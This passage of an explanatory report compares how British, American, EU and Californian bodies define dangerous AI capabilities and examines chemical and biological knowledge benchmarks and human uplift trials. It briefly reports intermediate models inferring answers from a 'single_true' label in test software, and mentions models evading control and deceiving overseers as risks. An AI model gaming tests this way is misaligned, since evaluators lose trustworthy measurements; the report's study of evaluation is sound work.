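| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May | Cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics, and cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July | General ability, cyber, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards in cyber and biology |
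| Kimi K3 | July, updated August | Cyber only, jointly with the UK institute |

In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI (2026) gave each of its five domains equal weight and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. Only one of the five domains, cyber, corresponds to a danger in the centre's mandate. The evaluation mainly provides evidence about a technological race, and little evidence about whether the model could help someone do serious harm.

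CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to a test of danger, but its biology section measures propensity, recording how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it shows that the model is willing to discuss such subjects, but not whether it would be useful. None of the three evaluations tested for help with chemical weapons. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI had released DualChem, the first public chemistry benchmark from one of CAISI's partnerships.

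The third evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included only a selection of cyber tests because of how the developer was hosting the model. Practical obstacles like this can narrow a test as much as policy can. The two institutes had earlier tested American models together. In December 2024, according to UK AISI, they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

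The US centre had since stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

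The centre still publishes advice on how to test, but it appears to have published no new assessment of a particular model since the summer. On 24 November it released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST also lists a recent guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation.

### Secret testing of cyber capability

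On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST has only a consultative role in setting up the process. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the deadline for the process as 1 August.

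Developers of covered models can choose to give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, the NSA can still assess a company's model if the company declines to join the access scheme.

The order sets up no equivalent process for biology, chemistry or loss of control. The American government may still be addressing these risks, because other agencies also test models. Anthropic, for example, has said that it works with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, to assess what information its models can provide about building them. OpenAI says a company cannot fully carry out these tests alone.

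### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act is vague about how, so independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission's AI Office, which published it in July 2025. Developers must comply with the Act, but they can choose whether to sign the code. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, said they had a strong incentive to sign because regulators would presume that signatories comply. But the *Code of Practice* (2025) says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the code.

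Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A company cannot leave out one of these dangers on the grounds that it is too small or too hard to measure. This is why OpenAI, which had removed persuasion from its own framework, wrote about manipulation again in the document it prepared for regulators.

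Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. They first list harms the model might cause to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, drawing on what they know about the model and similar ones, including past incidents, and on any relevant information from the AI Office. For each harm, they ask whether it comes from the model's most advanced capabilities, how far it could spread, and whether its source is an ability, a propensity such as making things up, or the way people use the model, for instance with little supervision. If they conclude that the risk is systemic, they write scenarios for it and evaluate it much as they would the four compulsory risks.

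Suppose a company finds the same bias in careers advice that the British researchers found. It would have to consider the finding, since discrimination affects a fundamental right. But it might conclude that older, weaker models give equally biased advice, so the harm does not come from advanced capabilities. It could then leave bias off its list of systemic risks without breaking the code.

The first draft, published in November 2024, would not have allowed this. It listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had shrunk to the present four, and discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights had moved to a second list of risks that companies might consider. Civil-society groups and several members of the European Parliament objected that this made the protection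 of rights optional.

Both sides could cite the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which fits pathogen risks better than biased advice. But the definition also includes fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage. As a compromise, the final code kept the four compulsory risks and required a search for others, including risks to rights.

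Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much that duty achieves. Companies set their own acceptable level of risk, though they must do so in advance. CSET noted that they have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only in limited circumstances. If a company searched carelessly for risks to rights and found none, the AI Office might learn that the search was careless, but the public probably would not.

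### California's definition

California's legislature took a narrower approach in SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

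- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The list does not include persuasion. If chatbots changed the result of an election, the law would not count it as a catastrophe, because no one would have died or lost property. Persuasion could still qualify as a means of theft, which includes theft by false pretences. The definition would therefore cover a model that, acting alone, deceived people into handing over more than $1 billion in a single incident. The single-incident requirement also excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence across millions of users.

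California's law does not count information that a model gives out if a similar version is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, the general kind of model that chatbots run on. This resembles OpenAI's net-new requirement, except that California compares a model with what is public now instead of with the tools of 2021. As with OpenAI's requirement, a developer cannot defend its model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous chatbot, because the law leaves other foundation models out of the comparison.

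### Why the lists differ

| Danger | UK institute | US centre | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the model acts without oversight |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not named | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Only as foreign influence | Yes | No |
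| Crime such as fraud | Yes | Not named | Only if the company finds a systemic risk | If the model commits it without oversight |
| Discrimination | Not a focus | Not named | Only if the company finds a systemic risk | No |
| Wider effects on society | Yes | Not named | Only if the company finds a systemic risk | No |

The British institute can keep a broad list because it is a research body, not a regulator, and adding a domain doesn't require anyone outside the institute to act. It can study overreliance on AI for years without deciding what level is unacceptable. It can also change the list easily, and in 2025 it was already exploring child sexual abuse material as a further area.

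A legislature has to be more exact, because a company needs to know whether the law applies to it and a court may have to decide whether the company broke it. This favours numbers, single incidents and acts that criminal law already defines, which suit weapons and theft much better than manipulation. The EU code combines the two approaches, with a fixed list for certainty and a search for risks the list has missed.

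The blanks for nuclear weapons probably have more to do with secrecy than with priorities. Britain and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and other parts of their governments hold the knowledge a test would need. The EU and California can list the danger without knowing how to test for it, because they leave companies to work out the tests. Even when a danger is publicly listed, the work on it may be secret. The British agenda, for example, names dual-use science as a domain but gives no details.

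American policy explains most of the remaining differences. The US centre's mandate covers influence only when it comes from an adversary's system. In September 2025, for example, the centre measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Under that mandate, it would have little reason to test whether an American chatbot manipulates American users.

### Do security mandates push out social harms?

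Critics argue that an institute focused on security will neglect harms that involve no adversary and no deaths. When Britain renamed its institute, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had cut bias out of its scope. Discrimination also dropped off the EU's compulsory list a month later. These decisions don't show that the harm is small, since a biased model can put millions of people at a slight disadvantage, and nobody may notice because each person sees only their own answers.

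British officials replied that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the careers study, which the institute presented as an example of its early work and promised to build on. But the 2025 agenda supports both men on other social harms. The institute started its work on societal resilience after its name changed, and planned to find out whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers leaves people better or worse off.

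UK AISI also gives security reasons for studying influence. A model good at manipulating people could help criminals trick staff into giving up passwords, and a model that had escaped control might deceive the people trying to stop it. These are good reasons, but they could gradually narrow the research to cases with an attacker. For now, the institute also studies harm that nobody intends, which may happen when a lonely person becomes dependent on a chatbot.

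Lutnick was blunter when he reorganised the American centre in 2025, saying that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. On this view, the mandate is meant to keep social harms off the list of things to test. The centre's tests of Chinese narratives are hard to reconcile with that, since they also involve officials judging what a model ought to say.

The objection is therefore strongest for the United States, and in Britain it applies mainly to bias. Universities and equality regulators could take over some of the British work, since the careers study needed no secret knowledge. But they would usually have to wait until a model was released, whereas the institute often tests models before then, when developers can still fix problems easily.

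## Question sets that test biological and chemical knowledge

Nearly every list of dangerous capabilities includes biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators usually begin with a knowledge probe, a set of questions that tests whether a model knows what a dangerous task requires. Most of the questions are about ordinary laboratory work that a weapon-maker would also have to do. A model that can't answer them is unlikely to be much help to someone making a weapon. If a model answers them well, evaluators have to look more closely to determine whether it is dangerous.

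### How evaluators build a knowledge probe

The work starts from a threat model, such as OpenAI's five stages of making a biological weapon. The company then considers where people usually fail. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published report on tests of that new model, OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (unwritten know-how). The company's four tests for novice-level help all concern this bottleneck, because questions about something that everyone can already look up would reveal little about risk.

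For TroubleshootingBench, one of the four, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down procedures they had used in the lab. If a procedure came from a published paper, they had to change several of its steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, each with a realistic mistake and a description of the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong and how to fix it. After other experts reviewed the questions, the set had 52 procedures and 156 questions. A harmless question of the same kind might give a bread recipe in which the water is hot enough to kill the yeast, and say that the loaf failed to rise.

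A model's score on such a test means little until people have taken it too, because the questions could be very easy or nearly impossible. Twelve other PhD scientists took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI made their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, the trigger score. GPT-6 Astra scored about 48%.

Astra passed the trigger on three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat it as having reached the High threshold for biology. The company said laboratory trials with people might still change that conclusion.

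Evaluators set their trigger scores in different ways. On a virology test that Anthropic and OpenAI both use, Anthropic takes note when a model matches the average expert score of 22%, while OpenAI's trigger is the experts' 80th percentile, or about 31%. A model that scored 27% would count as notable at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. A trigger is also less reliable when it is based on a small group of experts, because with twelve people the 80th percentile depends on how two or three of them did that day.

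### Multiple choice and open answers

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is an early public set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote 4,157 questions, and the set cost over $200,000 to develop. Its developers started from threat models. Because they planned to publish the questions, they asked about knowledge that precedes dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, rather than asking for it directly. They also removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. The set has since shrunk. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, lists 3,668 questions, of which only 408 are about chemistry.

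Researchers built WMDP mainly to test methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models. They needed a quick way to check that a model treated with such a method did badly on hazardous subjects and still did well on everything else. Thousands of questions that a computer can mark in minutes work well for this, but they are less suited to assessing risk. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, WMDP's designers did not optimise it for measuring practical laboratory knowledge.

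Multiple choice also rewards guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options gets about a quarter of the questions right, or about half if it can first rule out two implausible options on each question.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, made guessing much harder in its 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Virologists wrote and reviewed the 322 questions in the version that OpenAI uses. Each question describes a laboratory problem in detail, sometimes with an image, and then lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing at random whether each statement is true would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

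The 36 experts SecureBio recruited averaged 22% on this virology test. Because a question counts only if every statement in it is judged correctly, they could score this low while being right about most statements. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get only 22% of the questions fully right, and someone who judged 90% correctly would get 59%. The best models of September 2026 scored between 55% and 60%, so they may be much closer to the experts on individual statements than the totals suggest. Strict marking still has some merit, because a single wrong belief can ruin an experiment.

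Open questions have no list of options. The research organisation FutureHouse had written a multiple-choice set called ProtocolQA, in which a well-known published procedure contains a glaring error and the test-taker must work out how to fix the result. OpenAI turned 108 of these into short-answer questions, which it considers harder and more realistic. This seems right, since a scientist whose experiment fails has no list of possible explanations to choose from.

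The drawback is that somebody has to grade the answers. The AI Security Institute uses language models as graders but still regards checking them as a significant part of its work. Automatic grading can fail badly when the right answer is a design rather than a fact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company intends to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' safety checks. The grader could pass designs that would not work in a living cell and reject some approaches that might.

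### Book knowledge and laboratory skill

Much laboratory work has to be learned through practice, just as bakers learn to tell when dough is ready by handling it, even when a recipe says how long to knead. This is one reason people with the right textbook still fail.

OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, tried to test such knowledge with 60 multiple-choice questions that cover all five stages of making a weapon. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down the researchers who wrote particular papers or know people in the field. For others, only people who have tried the procedure know the answer. The trigger score is 80%, the score a panel of experts got when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. A panel usually does better than its average member, so this is a demanding standard. But with only 60 questions, a model whose true ability was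 exactly 80% could easily score anywhere from 70% to 90% by luck.

Written questions are a slightly odd way to test tacit knowledge, because once an expert has put the question and answer into words, a model can in principle learn the same thing from text. The questions don't test what remains, such as a steady hand or the ability to notice when a culture looks slightly wrong.

Astra's scores somewhat support this worry. OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench to depend on tacit knowledge of unpublished procedures, while ProtocolQA uses published ones, yet Astra scored 48% on the first and 41% on the second. If the model mainly lacked unwritten knowledge, one would expect it to score lower on TroubleshootingBench. The two sets have different writers and different kinds of error, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a high score on questions about "tacit knowledge" is probably weaker evidence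 of practical skill than the term suggests.

In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British institute AISI also warns that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives. The institute therefore tests separately what a model knows, whether it can write a complete protocol, and whether it can help when an experiment goes wrong.

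### What the British tests found

The institute developed two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools, and general knowledge of the subject. People with PhDs or equivalent experience, which could mean four or more years in biosecurity policy, scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. These scores are low for specialists partly because the questions are difficult by design, and partly because the sets are broad enough to include questions outside any one person's field. A model that beats this baseline knows more across the whole subject than a typical specialist, but may not know more than each specialist about that person's own work.

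The institute reports models' scores as percentages above or below the expert baseline, which is 38% in biology. In 2022 models scored 40% below that baseline, or about 23%, and they first overtook it at the beginning of 2024. In 2025 the best models scored 60% above it, which means about 61% (1.6 times 38%), not 98% (38% plus 60 percentage points). Even the best model still missed roughly two-fifths of the marks.

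Relative scores also make subjects hard to compare. A model that got 61% on both sets would be 60% above the experts in biology but 27% above them in chemistry. The institute describes chemistry as catching up with biology, and some of the remaining gap could be because the experts scored higher in chemistry.

The institute's protocol tasks cover biological procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. Models first wrote workable protocols, meaning ones that score at least five out of ten, in late 2024. They write in seconds what takes an expert several hours, and they can adjust the instructions to the reader's level. The institute's laboratory checks matter because two language models grade the protocols and could easily reward text that merely sounds professional.

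On troubleshooting questions, which are about experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could do so. The best model scored almost 90% above a baseline of 44%, which works out at a little under 84%.

A novice with a failed experiment may not know how to describe it, so the institute also tests models with pictures. The questions imitate how a beginner would ask for help with, for example, contamination, an instrument reading or the colonies in a dish. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks. Models used to give much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory, but in mid-2025 some beat the experts for the first time. This probably matters more for misuse than another gain in book knowledge, because a beginner can send a photograph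 without understanding what is in it.

All of these results come from models released by October 2025, and newer models may well do better.

### When a test wears out

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Public biology tests have saturated quickly. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, then rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk, though not on the VCT.

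Models could still score higher on the VCT, but it is no longer much use for the decision it was meant to inform, because the leading models passed both companies' trigger scores some time ago. Their scores are also so close that small details of the testing software can change their order. Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, and on the new one Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic rightly does not regard such differences as meaningful.

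OpenAI thinks that its 60-question set may be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, and it is considering retiring both. This is surprising for TroubleshootingBench, on which its best model scored 48%. One possible explanation is that some questions have ambiguous or mistaken answers, which would put the highest achievable score well below 100%. Almost two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, still listed TroubleshootingBench among its tests.

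A test that the strongest models already do well on can still be worth running on smaller models. If a model does badly on easy questions, evaluators can rule it out as a danger with little effort. Once a model does well on all of them, evaluators can no longer use the questions to show that it is safe.

### Refusals that hide ability

Many questions in a knowledge probe look like the dangerous requests that developers train models to refuse. If a grader marks a refusal as a wrong answer, a cautious model seems ignorant. OpenAI therefore reports two scores for its novice-level tests, the second of which counts every refusal as a correct answer. These were Astra's results:

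| Test | Type of answer | Trigger score | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | Short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra reaches the trigger on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. It got 63.3% of the 60 questions (38) with refusals counted as wrong and 90% (54) with them counted as right, so it must have refused or only partly answered about 16. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. The questions it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest, so its true ability could be higher or lower than that, anywhere between 63% and 90%.

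Counting refusals as correct is the safe choice, but training a model to refuse more then raises its adjusted score without teaching it any biology. Astra refused noticeably more than earlier models on some of the tests. OpenAI acknowledges the effect and attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training.

The method also fails when a model refuses most of the questions. While testing another pre-release model, SecureBio noted that two older models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, had refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two of its sets. If a model refuses 90% of the questions and answers the rest correctly, the share it is able to answer could be from 10% to 100%.

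It is better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. For its tests on known weapons, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which it had not trained to refuse. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic thinks this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions. OpenAI also tests helpful-only versions for its higher threshold, Critical. These versions don't always score better. On a test of predicting how small changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. Evaluators who want a cautious estimate should probably test both and take the higher score, as OpenAI did here.

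### Leaked questions and secret tests

A model may also do well because it has seen the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can easily include a published test. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Any public set, including WMDP, has this weakness, which is why OpenAI had its experts alter published procedures and has never published its 60 questions.

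Testing software can also leak information about the answers. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model received five candidate proteins and had to find which would bind to a target. OpenAI deliberately did not tell it that only one would. Some intermediate versions of its models worked this out from a label in the software that included "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts; scores alone would not have revealed it. The company has retired the test, partly for this reason.

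Evaluators also keep questions secret because the questions could help someone make a weapon. Good questions focus on the points where people trying to make one get stuck, so a list of them with expert answers would be close to a guide for getting past those points. For this reason, the British institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, and it published results for three picture tasks without naming the tasks.

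Secrecy makes the results harder to trust. Outsiders cannot see whether a question is ambiguous, whether the official answer is right, or whether the task has much to do with weapons, so they depend on what developers choose to disclose about their methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines what developers include and leave out in three of the more detailed reports.

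Evaluators can reduce the problem without publishing the questions. OpenAI publishes how it built each test, how many experts took it and where it set the trigger, so readers can see that one baseline comes from only twelve people. Outside groups can also write their own private tests and run them on several companies' models. This helps check what each company reports about its own models, although the public still has to trust the outside group.

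### Results from late 2026

The newest models do well on nearly all of the tests for novice-level help. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks that require a model to plan an entire complex virology process, both above Anthropic's trigger of 0.80. Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, and kept the corresponding safeguards. It judged that the model did not reach its higher threshold, at which a model could replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon.

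OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company again rated the model's biological and chemical capability High. SecureBio had tested the model before release, including a version with no biological safeguards, and had less than three weeks from getting access to delivering its final report. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but reports "mixed changes" compared with earlier models and no distinct jump.

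Since the easier questions no longer distinguish between the models, companies are writing tests of research ability. OpenAI now has four such tests for the Critical threshold, in which a model must predict the results of real experiments. One concerns a virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. The model predicts how well altered versions of the virus's outer shell will assemble, and OpenAI measures how closely the predicted ranking matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor and below OpenAI's trigger of 0.600. It also fell short on the other three tests.

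These results are reassuring, but the trigger scores are much less well supported than those for novices. OpenAI has no human expert scores to compare with for most of the new tests. It calls its triggers preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It relied largely on internal discussion and, for the three newest tests, a survey of 14 outside experts.

Asking a model to predict the results of real experiments helps with leaks, because the questions can use unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test that uses 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. No model could have memorised the answers, but the test will lose this advantage as the academics publish. The 21 results are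 also too few for precise conclusions.

Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, also stayed below the higher biology threshold in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but complained that the scores keep rising and outsiders can't tell which score would have been high enough. The complaint is fair, because no score corresponds to "replacing a rare specialist", whereas a trigger score for novices at least refers to how well experts did on the same questions, which people can check.

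Anthropic's experts found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that don't show up in its high scores on question sets. When they worked with it on open-ended problems, it gave figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses, and it was sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or more. Its plans were optimistic, and it readily revised them when challenged. People tended to carry its errors into the next step unless they knew how to challenge its advice.

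## Trials that measure how much a model helps a person

A model can do well on question sets and still help a beginner very little. The beginner may leave out details that an expert's question would include, fail to notice that an answer is wrong, or understand a correct answer but make a mistake in the lab, such as spilling the sample. But a beginner can also ask follow-up questions for weeks and compare answers from several models, which a question set doesn't allow. A score can therefore overstate or understate the help a person would get, so evaluators run uplift trials to measure that help directly.

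### How an uplift trial works

The organisers recruit people with little relevant experience and randomly assign them to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They block chatbots and AI summaries in search results for the internet-only group. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be keener or more able than people who don't.

Both groups then attempt a proxy task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) sets out what makes a good one. Above all, it must stay harmless even when a beginner makes a mistake. It should be hard enough that few people manage it without a model, because a model cannot raise a success rate that is already close to 100%. It should resemble what the attacker in the threat model would do, with the equipment they would have. It should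 also be split into stages that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, so that the organisers can see where they get stuck.

Where possible, graders measure something physical, and they don't know which group a sample came from. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* applies the same design outside biology, to hacking.

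### The first trials

In January 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI each published a trial in which people planned a biological attack on paper. RAND compared 15 small teams, some with a language model and some without, and found no significant difference. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which includes a comparison of uplift studies, lists RAND's p-value as 0.64. If the models had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The models' refusals also hindered RAND's teams, so the trial may have understated what the models could do.

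OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic's first trials, one with 30 experts and one in a laboratory with eight people, also found no clear uplift.

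These results gave companies no reason to think that the models of the time were dangerous. They did not settle whether biology should be a category, since companies track a category to notice when models become dangerous. Anthropic soon got a different result in a 2025 trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put that model under stricter protections, even though the company's trials at the time were very small.

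### What an odds ratio means

The AI Security Institute's comparison in 2025 gave a clearer result. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for those without one. The confidence interval, which is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.8 to 7.9. All of it is far above 1, the ratio that would mean both groups did equally well.

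Odds are successes divided by failures. If 20 people in 100 succeed without a model, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175 successes for every failure, or a success rate of about 54%. If only 2 people in 100 succeed without a model, the odds are about 0.02, and the same multiplication gives a success rate of about 9%. At the ends of the interval, the 20% rate would become 41% or 66%, and the 2% rate would become 5% or 14%.

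Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely". That is nearly right if success is rare without a model, since a rise from 2% to 9% is a little over fourfold. But a rise from 20% to 54% is only 2.7-fold, and if 30% of people could write a feasible protocol unaided, five times that share would be 150%, which is impossible.

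For a biology category, the starting rate matters as much as the ratio. If the success rate with a model is 54%, an ordinary non-expert using one would probably succeed. If it is 9%, most would still fail, but the number of people able to write a workable protocol would have more than quadrupled. Either way, the result is good evidence that models had made one stage of the work easier. It is also a reason to test later stages, because a person with a feasible protocol still has to carry it out.

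### Trials on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar ratio across a wider range of work. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the model group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

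Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them. Almost 90% of the model users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

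The exception was a long virology design task, where the internet-only group scored 0.58 and the model group 0.53, which is no real difference. The organisers had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the task, which would remove the model group's advantage if models help mostly by finding the right source. This explanation is uncertain because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

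The overall result also depends on fewer people than the total suggests. Ten participants without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned, which let the researchers compare each person with themselves, but ten people are a small sample of novices. The study strengthens the case for a biology category mainly because the gain appeared on so many different tasks. It does not show whether any of the participants could have done the work in a laboratory.

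### Trials in a laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology lab. OpenAI provided the models, according to the laboratory. Over about three days, the participants had to put a gene into bacteria and get them to make a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

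With groups this small, chance alone would put the model group at least that far ahead about a quarter of the time. The staff also gave hints to people who were stuck. After a second attempt, the model group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group but describes only one new success, which would make two. The pilot barely changes the case for a biology category, but it showed that such a trial is possible. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

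*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial about fifteen times as large. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. The model group could use the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off.

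Three core tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before passing them to the graders. People who dropped out counted as failures. These are the success rates, most of them from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

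| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The researchers had registered the last row in advance as their main measure, and on that measure participants with models did no better than those without. Their success rate was 0.79 times the rate without models, but the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a large reduction in success to a rate more than two and a half times as high. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Successes were so few that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

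Even so, the trial makes a very large effect unlikely. Only four people in the model group completed all three core tasks, whereas about 19 would have done so if the models had multiplied the odds by 4.7, as in the British protocol-writing study.

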